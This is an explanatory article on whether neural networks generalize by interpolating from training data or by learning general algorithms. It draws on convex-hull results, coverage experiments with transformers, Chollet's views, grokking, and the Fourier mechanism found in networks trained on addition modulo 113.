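# Whether interpolation and algorithm learning are distinct explanations of how neural networks generalize

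## What the two explanations claim

A machine learning system generalizes when it gives correct outputs for inputs it was not trained on. Neural networks often generalize well, and researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that the training data covered the new input and the network interpolated the answer from similar examples. The other is that the network learned a general algorithm, which gives the right answer for any input of the relevant kind. It is also unclear whether these two explanations are distinct.

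Both explanations can account for a correct answer to a new input. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The network trained on a random 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and after long training it gave the right remainder for nearly all the others. Suppose it had not trained on 110 + 5 and correctly answered 2. It could have interpolated from the dozens of training pairs with the same remainder, such as 109 + 6 or 1 + 1, and from near neighbours such as 110 + 4, or it may have learned an algorithm for addition.

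The training set is the set of examples an optimization procedure uses to adjust the network's weights. A held-out test consists of examples that researchers keep out of training and use afterwards to measure accuracy. A test is in-distribution when its inputs come from the same random source as the training inputs, as the remaining 40% of pairs do here, and out-of-distribution when they come from another source, such as sums of longer numbers. The representation space is the space of internal activation vectors that the network maps its inputs to. A lookup table stores an answer for each listed input and has no answer for any other input. A kernel function scores how similar two inputs are.

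### Four meanings of "interpolation"

Authors use the word for at least four things, and a network can do one of them without doing the others.

In numerical analysis, a curve interpolates a set of points when it passes through all of them. Deep learning researchers similarly say a network is in the "interpolation regime" when it has zero error on its training set. Zero training error implies nothing about the network's error on new inputs. Freeborn cites a 2017 finding by Zhang and colleagues that networks can fit random labels perfectly, and random labels contain no pattern that applies to new inputs.

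Interpolation also has a geometric meaning. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, count a prediction as interpolation when the new input lies in the convex hull of the training inputs, and as extrapolation otherwise. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. The hull of two points is the line segment between them, and the hull of three points is a filled triangle. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) emphasizes that this meaning is independent of exact fit. The hull depends only on the training inputs, so a perfect fit cannot turn a prediction outside the hull into interpolation.

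According to Freeborn, the machine learning researcher François Chollet holds that interpolation instead takes place along a curved surface. Under the manifold hypothesis, natural data such as photographs occupy a low-dimensional surface within the space of all possible pixel arrays. A new image can then lie between training images along this surface but outside their hull, much as a point partway along an arc lies off the straight line between its ends.

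In the last sense, a system interpolates when it predicts the answer for a new case from that case's similarity to training cases, for instance by copying the label of the nearest one. This definition requires neither a hull nor a surface. The dispute over whether interpolation differs from algorithm learning concerns this sense, and "interpolation" has this meaning from here on except where the text mentions the hull. Similarity is always measured in some space, such as pixels, activations or the number line, so a claim of interpolation is incomplete until it specifies the space.

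### The convex hull result and the reply

Balestriero and colleagues used the hull definition to argue against the common view that deep networks succeed because they interpolate. Their main theorem, which they credit to Bárány and Füredi (1988), concerns N training points drawn uniformly at random from a ball in d dimensions. They state that as d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is below it.

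The number of points needed is actually much higher. The probability that a new point falls inside the hull equals the average share of the ball's volume that the hull fills. *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues, 2018) proves that this share stays near zero until N reaches roughly d^(d/2). It also gives a threshold of about e^(d/2) for Gaussian (bell-curve) data. For points in a cube, Dyer, Füredi and McDiarmid showed that the threshold is about 2.14^d, a result restated in *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz, 2020). The lower figure seems instead to be the number of points one can draw before any of them lands inside the hull of the rest.

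| Data | Samples needed | d = 8 | d = 30 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, as Balestriero and colleagues state it | 2^(d/2)/d | 2 | about 1,100 | about 10^13 |
| Ball, as Bonnet and colleagues prove it | d^(d/2) | about 4,100 | about 10^22 | 10^100 |
| Cube | 2.14^d | about 440 | about 8 billion | about 10^33 |
| Gaussian | e^(d/2) | about 55 | about 3.3 million | about 5 × 10^21 |

These are limits for large d, so the entries for eight dimensions are rough guides at best. The correction strengthens the paper's conclusion, since a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels already has 784 dimensions and no training set has close to the number of samples required. The data may lie on a low-dimensional surface, but that doesn't solve the problem. In one of the paper's simulations, the points lay along a one-dimensional curve, and the number of samples still had to grow exponentially because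 the curve bent through all the surrounding dimensions.

Balestriero and colleagues anticipated the objection that networks interpolate among their activations rather than among pixels. They randomly picked some of the 512 activations that a standard image network produces and measured the share of test images that fell inside the training hull. With 10 activations from a pretrained network, the share was 90 to 95% across three image collections. With 30, it was 14% for MNIST (handwritten digits), 1% for ImageNet (a large collection of photographs) and zero for CIFAR (small colour photographs). The training sets held between 50,000 and a million images, far more than the 1,100 given by the paper's own formula, so the measurements fit the higher thresholds better.

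Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepting the geometry but rejecting the choice of space. His simplest illustration has two artificial neurons, each responding most strongly at a different position along a line. A test point between two training points on the line is inside their hull. Plotting the same three points by the two neurons' activity bends the line into an arc, which puts the test point off the segment that joins the training points.

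He also looked for low-dimensional structure in real networks. He trained classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 whose last hidden layer had 128 units. For each classifier, he trained an autoencoder, a second network that compresses those 128 activations to 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and then reconstructs them. He fed the reconstructions back into the frozen classifier. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve accuracy, and in a space of that size almost all test images fell inside the convex hull of the training data. The better classifiers needed fewer dimensions.

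At 16 dimensions, about half the test images fell outside the hull, so Bonnasse-Gahot could test whether hull membership or distance to the nearest training example better predicted correct classification. Distance was the better predictor. Images outside the hull but close to a training example were usually classified correctly, while those inside it but far from any example were at risk of being misclassified. The pattern failed for some distance measures in his weakest networks, and he claims it only for simple classifiers. The result is evidence about the fourth meaning of interpolation, similarity to examples, and shows that hull membership is a poor proxy for that similarity.

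How far an input lies outside the hull matters, as well as whether it lies outside at all. According to *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021), every CIFAR-10 test image lies outside the hull in pixel space, by about 27% of the hull's diameter. Training shapes the boundaries between classes inside the hull, and these boundaries extend a limited way beyond it, so on this account a correct answer outside the hull still depends on the boundaries formed inside.

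The sums modulo 113 are the clearest example of why the hull definition cannot settle the dispute. If each pair (a, b) is plotted as a point on a 113 by 113 grid, nearly every held-out pair lies inside the hull of the training pairs. But transformers usually receive their inputs in a different coding, where each number has its own coordinate, set to 1 if that number is present and 0 otherwise. Every pair is then a corner of a high-dimensional solid, and no corner is an average of other corners, so every held-out pair lies outside the hull. The classification therefore depends on the coding, even when the network is the same. Freeborn's network also reached near-perfect training accuracy long before its accuracy on held-out pairs rose. Its behaviour on those pairs changed completely over that period, while their position relative to the hull stayed the same in either coding.

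Freeborn thinks both camps are probably right, in that most predictions are extrapolation by the hull definition and close to interpolation on the learned surface. He calls their dispute a "proxy battle" because it substitutes a measurable question for the harder one of whether a network has learned real structure in its subject.

### What counts as an algorithm

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure with intermediate states that gives the right output for every input of a given kind, whether or not it has been seen before. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for studying any system that processes information. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to language models. The computational level concerns what the system computes. In Marr's example of a cash register, the total must not depend on the order of the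 items, and that requirement comes from arithmetic, whatever is inside the machine. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps the system uses. The implementation level concerns the hardware, which for a network means its units and weights.

At the computational level, addition modulo 113 is a single line of mathematics, but many procedures can carry it out. One can count up b times from a, returning to 0 after 112; add the digits in columns and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more; turn a dial with 113 marks through a steps and then b more; or look up the answer in a complete table of 12,769 entries. The claim that a network has learned an algorithm is about this middle level, the procedure, whereas the network's test accuracy is primarily evidence about the computational level.

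The claim that a network has learned an algorithm is always true in a weak sense, because any network carries out a fixed series of operations. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) notes that engineers can write many classical algorithms directly as layers of a network, with one step per layer. According to that paper, the informative question is which particular algorithm the trained parameters implement. Interpolation also has a weak sense. Freeborn points out that a network with the most common type of unit literally computes a function made of flat pieces joined at their edges, so every such network is a curve fitter. If both descriptions are true of all networks in these weak senses, neither explains why one network generalizes and another does not.

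It is hard to identify a network's procedure from tests alone, because two procedures can agree on every input in a finite test and still differ. Sometimes they give different outputs on inputs outside the test. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) gives the example of networks that learn to add real numbers accurately over their training range but fail outside that range because they have not recovered the rule of addition. More testing would expose such a difference, but procedures can also give the same output for every possible input and differ only in their steps.

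The hierarchical equality task in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) illustrates this. The task is to look at two pairs, say of faces, and judge whether the relation within one pair (same expression or different) matches the relation within the other. The obvious method is to judge whether the faces in each pair match, then compare the two judgements. If every face either smiles or frowns, another method is to count the smiles among all four faces and answer yes when the number is even. The two methods agree on all 16 possible inputs, but the counting method never represents whether two faces match, so it would be wrong to explain its success by saying that it does. If a third expression, neutral, is added, the methods no longer always agree. When one pair has a frowning face and a neutral one, and the other has two smiling faces, the counting method gives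 yes because there are two smiles, but the correct answer is no because only the second pair matches.

A network's errors sometimes reveal the steps it used to reach an answer. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment by McCoy and colleagues in which GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, counted the letters in a list. Its accuracy was 97% when the answer was 30 and 17% when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in written text. How common a number is in text would not affect a procedure that counts one letter at a time. This kind of evidence is unavailable when a network makes no errors.

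Freeborn adds a criterion of economy from information theory. A hypothesis captures a real pattern only if stating the hypothesis, plus whatever details of the data it leaves open, takes fewer bits than listing the data. Listing the answers to the 7,661 training pairs takes about 52,000 bits, and the list grows with every pair added, while the rule of modular addition fits in a line however many pairs there are. The criterion separates a rule from a lookup table in principle, but it is harder to apply to a network. Freeborn's transformer has roughly 400,000 parameters, judging by its layer widths, so its raw size is far larger than that of the table it supposedly compresses. The relevant measure is the length of the shortest adequate description of the trained function, and nobody can simply read that off the weights.

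### Where the two may coincide

The main worry about the dispute starts from the representation space. Freeborn splits a network into a function r, which maps an input to a point in that space, and a function g, which maps the point to an output. If g works purely by similarity, it compares r(x) for a new input x with the training examples' points r(x₁), r(x₂) and so on, and outputs the label of the nearest.

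How well this works depends on r. Suppose r places the two numbers on separate circles, so that two pairs are close when their first numbers are close and their second numbers are close. The closest neighbours of 50 + 20 are then 51 + 20, 49 + 20, 50 + 21 and 50 + 19, whose labels are 71 and 69. Copying any of these labels gives a wrong answer. Averaging them gives the correct answer, 70, but averaging fails where the remainders wrap around. The corresponding neighbours of 100 + 13 have the labels 1 and 112, which average to 56.5, while the correct answer is 0.

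If r instead places each pair on a single dial, at the mark reached by turning a steps and then b more, all pairs with the same remainder land on the same point. Each remainder has 113 pairs, about 68 of them in the training set, so a held-out pair always has training examples at distance zero, and copying their label is always correct. A network that does this has interpolated in its representation space, and it has also added the two numbers, since turning a dial twice is one of the procedures for modular addition listed above. Nanda and colleagues, whose analysis Freeborn follows, found that a network trained on this task does add by composing rotations.

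In general, if r sends two inputs to the same point exactly when the algorithm gives them the same answer, then predicting by similarity in the space r maps to and executing the algorithm yield the same output for every input whose answer occurs in the training set. They may also be two descriptions of the same process inside the network, one of where the point lies and the other of how the network computed it. One can object that r has then already computed the result, and the comparison with examples only attaches a label to it. This objection is strong for the dial but weaker for a space with only approximately the right structure, where nearby points share an answer in most regions but not all, and where the nearest examples do affect the output.

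Freeborn presents modular addition as a choice between a lookup table spread across the weights and a procedure that computes the remainder. He argues that held-out pairs distinguish the two because they are not near the training pairs in any straightforward sense, unless, he adds in parentheses, the network has somehow internalized the modular structure of the task. The dispute is about networks that have done so. In such a network's learned space, the held-out pairs are close to the training pairs, so success on them rules out the lookup table but does not show whether the network is interpolating in that space or running the algorithm.

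## The case that training coverage explains success

According to the coverage explanation, a network answers a new input correctly because the training data contained enough evidence to infer the answer, and it fails where that evidence is missing. Critics of language models often make this claim by calling the models' behaviour "pattern matching", usually without specifying which answers pattern matching could produce. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines pattern matching precisely enough for a computer to list those answers before anyone tests the network.

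### The definition of coverage

The definition applies to tasks where the input is a fixed number of tokens (symbols) and the output is a single token. A fragment is the tokens at some chosen positions in the input, and its context is the rest of the input. Two fragments are functionally k-equivalent in a training set if they appear in at least k of the same contexts and give the same output in every context they share. The number k sets how much evidence the definition requires.

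The substitution graph contains every possible input, including those absent from the training set. A line joins two inputs if replacing one fragment of the first with a k-equivalent fragment produces the second. The k-coverage of the training set consists of the training inputs and every input reachable from them along these lines.

Suppose k is 1 and the training set has three examples:

- (A, B, C) → T
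- (D, E, C) → T
- (A, B, F) → U

The fragments AB and DE both give T in the context C, so they are equivalent. Replacing AB with DE in the third example gives (D, E, F), which is therefore covered, with the predicted answer U. The input (G, H, F) is not covered, because GH appears in no training example. Adding the example (G, H, C) → T would cover it. If k were 2, (D, E, F) would not be covered, because AB and DE share only one context.

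Coverage depends only on the training data and k, so it is the same for every network. It does not guarantee a correct answer, because AB and DE might both give T with C by coincidence but behave differently in general. The prediction for (D, E, F) could then be wrong. A larger k makes such coincidences less likely.

### Experiments with random tables

Chang and colleagues tested the idea on a task with two hidden steps. One table turns the tokens x₁ and x₂ into an intermediate token b, and a second table turns b and x₃ into the output. In the basic version, the network sees only the three input tokens and the output. The researchers used 50 tokens and filled both tables at random, which removed regularities such as symmetry and made substitution the main way to reach a new answer.

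Training examples used only 70% of the entries in each table. One test set used those entries in new combinations, and every input in a second set needed at least one entry absent from training. The main network was an eight-layer, 96-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a transformer design that OpenAI released in 2019. It was trained from random starting weights.

The researchers grouped the test inputs by the highest k at which they were covered. With 10,000 training examples, accuracy rose with k. The network learned inputs with strong evidence much sooner than those with weak evidence, which still lagged after very long training. On inputs that needed an unseen table entry, accuracy stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, no matter how long training lasted.

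A training set of 5,000 examples already put every input in the first test set within 1-coverage, so one shared context was not sufficient in practice. Coincidences probably explain part of this. Two unrelated fragments agree in a shared context about one time in 50, and there are far more unrelated pairs than related ones. For the set of 10,000 examples, a rough calculation suggests that over a third of 1-equivalent pairs of first-step fragments match by coincidence, compared with about 1% of 2-equivalent pairs.

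The chance-level score confirms that the test had no leaks, but it is not evidence against algorithm learning. The entries of a random table are independent of each other, so no learner could have beaten chance on an entry it had never seen. The evidence for the coverage explanation is that accuracy varied with k among inputs whose answers the training data did determine.

Chang and colleagues also found that inputs sharing an intermediate token b had similar activation vectors at certain layers and positions. These clusters were tighter for inputs with a higher k, and inputs outside coverage formed none. To test whether the network used the clusters, they ran it on one input and replaced a single activation vector with the corresponding vector from an input with a different b. At the clustered positions, this moved the output towards the second input's answer.

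Both explanations predict these clusters: under substitution the network treats equivalent fragments alike, and under an algorithm the cluster acts as the intermediate state b of the two-step procedure. The two explanations therefore give the same account of what the trained network does on covered inputs. They differ on how it learned to do this, and the effect of k suggests that it built the intermediate state from shared contexts.

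### How much data coverage requires

The definition also predicts how the amount of training data needed grows with n, the number of tokens. Chang and colleagues prove that a learner that generalizes exactly as far as k-coverage allows needs about n^c examples to answer all the new combinations, where c = 2.5 − 0.5/k. The exponent is 2 for k = 1 and 2.25 for k = 2, and it approaches 2.5 as k grows. Each table has n² entries, and there are n³ possible inputs. For k of 2 or more, they also prove that smaller training sets are insufficient for some two-step tasks. Both results ignore logarithmic factors.

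The exponent follows from a short calculation:

1. If the training set has N examples, it contains each possible input with probability p of about N/n³.
2. Two fragments with the same b have n possible contexts in common, and both appear in training in about np² of them.
3. When np² is small, the probability that they share at least k contexts is roughly (np²)^k.
4. Each b has about n fragments. Substitution can connect them all only if a typical fragment has at least one equivalent partner, which requires n(np²)^k to be at least about 1.
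5. Solving for N gives n^(2.5 − 0.5/k).

To measure the exponent, the researchers varied n from 50 to 200 and looked for the smallest training set that produced 99% accuracy on new combinations soon after the network fitted its training data. They repeated this for three sizes of GPT-2 and three tasks. In the parallel task, two separate first steps feed into a final step.

| Task | 68M parameters | 96M parameters | 1.5B parameters |
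|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps | 2.13 | 2.26 | 2.28 |
| Parallel first steps | 2.47 | 2.35 | 2.17 |
| Three steps | 2.61 | 2.50 | 2.60 |

They also tested Mamba, an architecture that keeps a running summary of its input instead of using attention as a transformer does. Its exponent on the two-step task also fell within the predicted range, although training became unstable above 100 tokens.

The two-step results agree with the theorem but test it only loosely. Nobody measured the k that the networks effectively required, so any exponent from 2 to 2.5 would have fitted. The researchers located each minimum training set size only to within about 25%, which could shift an exponent by around 0.2 over a fourfold range of n. That is too imprecise to identify k, or to tell whether the fall from 2.47 to 2.17 in the parallel task is real. A network with about 20 times as many parameters still needed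 data that grew at a similar rate, which matters more for the coverage explanation.

### When one variable acts through two paths

The coverage account also predicts that networks will struggle with tasks where few inputs are interchangeable. Chang and colleagues changed the two-step task so that x₂ both helped determine b and affected the output directly. An everyday equivalent is a shop where the item and the customer's country determine a price band, and the country also determines the tax. Two item-and-country pairs in the same price band are interchangeable only if the country is the same. In the original task, each pair of first tokens has about 35 interchangeable partners among the table entries used in training, but in the modified task it has fewer than one on average.

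Under standard training, GPT-2 failed to reach full accuracy on the modified task, even when trained on 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible combinations. The version with 1.5 billion parameters did no better, and Mamba also failed. One network reached 96% accuracy after 36,000 passes through the training data, but its activations clustered by the combination of b and x₂ and hardly at all by b alone.

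A network with separate intermediate states for each value of x₂ can be running an equally correct procedure, because the final answers contain no evidence for a single b shared across those values. One could rename the intermediate tokens separately for each x₂, adjust the second table to match, and leave every output unchanged. Separate states therefore don't show that the network missed the algorithm's true intermediate state. The low accuracy under standard training better supports the coverage account, because it follows from the shortage of interchangeable fragments.

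Chain-of-thought training, which teaches a network to write out the intermediate tokens before its answer, reduced the amount of data needed. The exponent for the three-step task fell from about 2.6 to 1.76, and tasks with two, three and five steps had nearly the same exponent. Chang and colleagues interpret this as the result of turning a long problem into a series of one-step problems. Chain-of-thought training also improved accuracy on the two-path task, but not to the 100% that the ordinary two-step task reached under the same conditions. The activations still depended partly on x₂, though some dependence is unavoidable because the network needs x₂ to compute the output.

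### Success outside coverage

Chang and colleagues do not claim that substitution explains all generalization. They describe two other mechanisms that can let a network generalize beyond coverage, and they call their list preliminary. One is using a general property of a function. For instance, a network that treats addition as commutative can infer 9 + 4 from 4 + 9 without any shared context. The other is reusing an operation in several places. If both steps of a task use the same table, an entry learned in the first step is also available in the second. The main experiments ruled out this reuse by giving each step a different table.

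These exceptions make the account falsifiable. Anyone with the training data can compute its coverage in advance, and a network that reliably answers inputs outside that coverage cannot be relying on substitution alone. Success inside coverage does not confirm the account, because a network that has learned a general algorithm will also succeed there.

Freeborn's modular addition network succeeds on inputs outside the coverage of its training set. Adding two different numbers from 0 to 112 to the same third number always gives different remainders modulo 113, so no number can substitute for another. The training set therefore covers none of the held-out pairs. Commutativity could account for the network's success on about 60% of these pairs, since training included them in the reverse order, but not on the rest. Substitution of fragments cannot explain this result, though similarity in a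 learned space such as the single dial might.

The random tables also limit what we can conclude about language models from these experiments. A random table has no rule shorter than the table itself, so the network had no general algorithm to find beyond the division into steps. Arithmetic and natural language have many regularities that a network could use, and the same fact can be useful at any stage of an argument. The experiments show how networks behave when substitution is the main way to reach an answer, but not how often language models depend on it.

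Chang and colleagues suggest that coverage may explain some weaknesses of language models, such as the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" fails to infer that B is A. This is plausible because the first statement provides no shared context for the second, but their experiments did not test it. Their definition of coverage applies only to fixed-length inputs, and they leave extending it to variable lengths and natural data for future work.

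### Module coverage

Chang and colleagues tested new inputs to a fixed task. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) instead tested new tasks built from familiar parts, which they call modules. They gave small transformers a sequence of functions to apply to a string of letters, and tested the models on sequences absent from training. Direct models learned to output only the final result, and step-by-step models to write out the result of each function.

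In one dataset, each function replaced every letter with another according to a random one-to-one table. Different sequences of these functions almost always have different effects. When all sequences had the same length, between two and six functions, and no padding, direct models scored 0% on new sequences, while step-by-step models scored close to 100%.

The second dataset used ordinary string operations, such as sorting the letters, extracting the vowels and finding the most frequent letter. Different sequences of these operations often give the same result, which Pruthi and colleagues call composition equivalence. For example, finding the most frequent letter and then sorting gives the same result as sorting first. For sequences of six functions, the accuracy of direct models rose from near zero, when no test sequence had an equivalent in training, to about 80% when all of them did.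 This suggests that the direct models were mostly applying overall functions they had already learned from different sequences.

That conclusion depends on a broad definition of equivalence. Pruthi and colleagues counted two sequences as equivalent if their outputs matched on just 1% of inputs, or if a chain of such matches connected them, so equivalent sequences could disagree on most inputs. When they required a 95% match, direct models still scored 84% on test sequences that had no equivalent in training by this standard. They attribute this to weaker equivalences that the stricter threshold missed. That explanation is likely, but it implies that partial overlap between functions was enough to produce high accuracy.

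Pruthi and colleagues measured module coverage by comparing how often each function occurred at each position in the training and test sequences. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the frequencies match and grows as functions in the test sequences appear more often at positions where they were rare in training. A second version compares pairs of adjacent functions. As the positional divergence increased, accuracy fell steadily for both kinds of model.

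The decline in step-by-step models is stronger evidence for the role of training coverage. These models could apply the individual functions to new strings and chain them in new orders, which resembles running an algorithm, but their performance depended on where each function appeared in the list. An exact procedure for applying a list of functions would work equally well at every position.

Pruthi and colleagues found a similar effect of equivalence in Llama3-8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter language model. They fine-tuned it to predict the outputs of programs from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that contains several programs for the same problem. Accuracy on held-out programs improved substantially when the fine-tuning data included other programs for the same problems, and only slightly when it did not. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this. Accuracy on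 a few functions improved even without such overlap, and the programs differed in ways the researchers could not control. They do not claim that equivalence is the only cause.

### Chollet's store of programs

In *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, François Chollet (2023) applies a looser version of the coverage explanation to language models in general. He compares a language model to a database that contains programs as well as facts. The database is continuous, so users can retrieve points between the stored items as well as the items themselves.

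Chollet starts from word2vec, a 2013 Google model that represented words as vectors. Subtracting "man" from the vector for "king" and adding "woman" gave a vector close to "queen", so a fixed shift in the space worked as a small program for turning male nouns into female ones. He thinks language models contain millions of more complex programs of this kind. In a request to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare, the words "rewrite in the style of" select the program, and the poem and "Shakespeare" are its inputs. A slightly different wording selects a nearby program that behaves a little differently. He describes this as a mental model and recommends using others alongside it.

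The 2025 edition of *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet's textbook with Matthew Watson, goes further and describes a deep network as a chain of continuous geometric transformations, which suits perception well but suits discrete steps, such as carrying a digit, poorly. According to the book, a transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of additions gets most new sums right but keeps making errors, because it interpolates between the sums it has seen. Chollet's slides for the talk *The missing rungs on the ladder to general AI* (2023) contrast a list of answers to "two plus x", one of them wrong, with a short procedure that adds any two numbers. He places language models mostly at the level of the list.

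Chollet's account involves two kinds of interpolation, and only interpolation between inputs supports the claim that models fail on unfamiliar inputs. It means estimating a new sum from similar sums, which becomes unreliable far from the training examples. Interpolating between programs means finding a new program near those already stored. Suppose a model has learned one program that moves every letter of a text forward one place in the alphabet and another that moves it three. A program halfway between them might move each letter two places. The model would have found this program by interpolation, but the program could be correct for every text, including texts unlike any in training.

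Chollet's argument that language models cannot compute reliably on unfamiliar inputs therefore holds only if the stored programs themselves work by interpolating between inputs. The textbook claims that they often do, but this has to be established for each program. The network's continuity is not enough to establish it, because a continuous transformation can still compute exactly. Turning a dial, for example, performs exact modular addition. Ordinary addition may be harder to represent as a continuous transformation, because changing one digit can alter every digit to its left, as when 999 becomes 1,000.

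Interpolating between programs limits which programs a model can reach. Two letter shifts have a natural midpoint, but sorting a string and extracting its vowels do not, and doing one after the other is not a point between them. Pruthi and colleagues' direct models failed at this kind of combination when the overall function was new. Their step-by-step models often succeeded by writing out each result and applying the next function to it, which is composition rather than interpolation.

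The ability to form new programs is also Chollet's main concern. In the 2024 podcast interview *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, Patel suggested that larger models learn more general ways of reasoning. Chollet agreed but denied that this amounts to intelligence, which he defines as the ability to master any new task quickly from very little data. A model could store an exact algorithm for addition and still lack that ability. His position in the interview is therefore compatible with the claim that networks learn general algorithms, provided that training included examples of the task.

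Chollet's account is harder to test than k-coverage because it has no rule for deciding in advance which tasks are familiar. If a model succeeds, one can always suppose that its training data contained a similar program. Chollet told Patel that he would change his mind if he saw many cases of a model adapting on the fly to tasks that were novel relative to its training data. But as Pruthi and colleagues point out, the contents of large language models' training sets are mostly unknown, so it is hard to show that a task is novel.

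## The case that networks learn general algorithms

Researchers who have examined the internals of networks that add numbers modulo 113 claim that some trained networks contain identifiable steps that compute the answer. They also claim that these steps explain success on new inputs better than any resemblance to the training examples does. Substituting familiar fragments cannot explain how a network does this addition, because no number can stand in for another.

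Similarity between the raw inputs doesn't help here either. Each number enters the network as a separate symbol, so the training pairs most similar to a new pair share one of its numbers in the same position, and they always have a different remainder. A network that succeeds must have learned some other structure from the examples.

### Grokking

Finding that structure can take a long time. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) gave small transformers part of the table for an operation on two symbols and tested whether they could fill in the rest. In one experiment, the operation was division modulo 97 and the training set was half the table. Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely rose for the first 100,000 steps, then approached 100% after about a million. The researchers named this late jump "grokking".

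Smaller training sets mostly delayed the jump. When networks learned to combine permutations of five objects, cutting the training data from 30% to 25% of the table lengthened the median training time by 40 to 50% for each percentage point removed, but the networks still reached full accuracy. On other operations, they never generalized. With x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorized their training examples, even when those made up 95% of the table. Training on most of a table is therefore not enough for a network to fill in the rest, at least within the training time allowed.

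Grokking on its own is weak evidence that a network has learned an algorithm. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports a milder form of grokking in networks trained on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, using a slightly unusual training setup. Nobody knows of a short exact procedure for recognizing handwriting or judging a review, so a late jump in accuracy can occur without one. The case that networks learn an algorithm for modular addition depends on what researchers found inside them.

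### The Fourier algorithm

The proposed algorithm uses the dial from the first section, on which adding means turning. It is named after Fourier analysis, which describes functions as sums of waves. Let p be the modulus and k a whole number called the frequency, which sets how many marks the dial turns for each unit added. To add 3 and 4 modulo 5 with k = 1, the steps are:

1. Turn the numbers into angles. The number a becomes the angle 2πka/p, stored as a cosine and a sine. Each unit is a fifth of a turn, or 72°, so 3 becomes 216° and 4 becomes 288°.
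2. Add the angles. The rule cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B gives the cosine of the total from the stored values, here −0.81. A similar rule gives the sine, 0.59. These are the cosine and sine of 144°, which is two fifths of a turn. The total was 504°, but a full turn changes nothing, so the algorithm needs no separate step to subtract 5.
3. Score every candidate answer c by cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p). The score is 1 when c is the correct remainder and lower otherwise.

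The correct answer, 2, scores 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.31, and 0 and 4 score −0.81. Repeating the calculation with k = 2 and adding the scores widens the gap:

| Candidate c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

The second frequency matters more when the modulus is large. With p = 113 and k = 14, moving 8 numbers along turns the dial by 112 marks, one short of a full turn. An answer that is off by 8 therefore scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the result in two-layer networks as a majority vote among frequencies.

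### The evidence inside one network

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reconstructed this algorithm from the weights and activations of a one-layer transformer. They trained it on a random 30% of the 12,769 pairs modulo 113, half the share that Freeborn used, and tested it on the rest. Test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

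A modulus of 113 allows 56 distinct frequencies, and the trained network relied on five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If those frequencies carried equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is 16 away, would score about 2.6. The small number of frequencies is more telling than the presence of waves in the output, because even a complete lookup table that gave 1 to the correct answer and 0 to the others would be mathematically a sum of the waves in step 3. That table would use all 56 frequencies equally.

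The hidden layer is also more informative than the output. Nanda and colleagues found ten directions in its activations, one for the cosine and one for the sine at each of five frequencies. The cosine or sine of the summed angle accounted for 93 to 98% of the variation along each direction. So the network had an intermediate state corresponding to step 2 before it scored any answer.

They then removed parts of the computation to see which ones the network needed. They measured the effect by the loss, which is lower when the network assigns more probability to the correct answer. Assigning equal probability to all 113 possible answers gives a loss of 4.7, and the trained network's loss was 0.00000024.

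- Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss significantly.
- Removing everything except the five frequencies cut the loss by 70%.
- Keeping only the ten hidden directions halved the loss.
- Removing the ten directions and keeping the rest raised it to 5.27, worse than guessing.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used three or four frequencies each. The frequencies differed from network to network, but as before, removing them left performance worse than chance, and removing the others improved it.

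These interventions show that the network depends on the waves, which a pattern in the activations alone could not establish. The account of step 2 is less complete. The network's neurons can't multiply cosines and sines directly, because they only add up weighted inputs and replace negative totals with zero. Nanda and colleagues traced some of the multiplication to two attention heads, which combine information from different input positions. They also replaced 433 of the 512 hidden neurons with simple wave formulas, which raised the loss by only 3%. This supports their description of what the neurons compute but doesn't fully explain how the neurons compute it.

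### From memorizing to computing

Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies the final network used, so they could measure how much each saved earlier version relied on them. Until about pass 1,400, the network fitted its training pairs without using these frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, accuracy on training and test pairs hardly changed, but removing the frequencies made the network's answers on the training pairs worse and worse. The network was producing the same correct answers by a different method. Test accuracy jumped only afterwards, as the remains of the memorized solution disappeared.

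This is good evidence that memorization and algorithm learning are not rival descriptions of a single process, since they left different traces in the same network. It also means that we cannot tell from correct answers on training pairs alone which method produced them.

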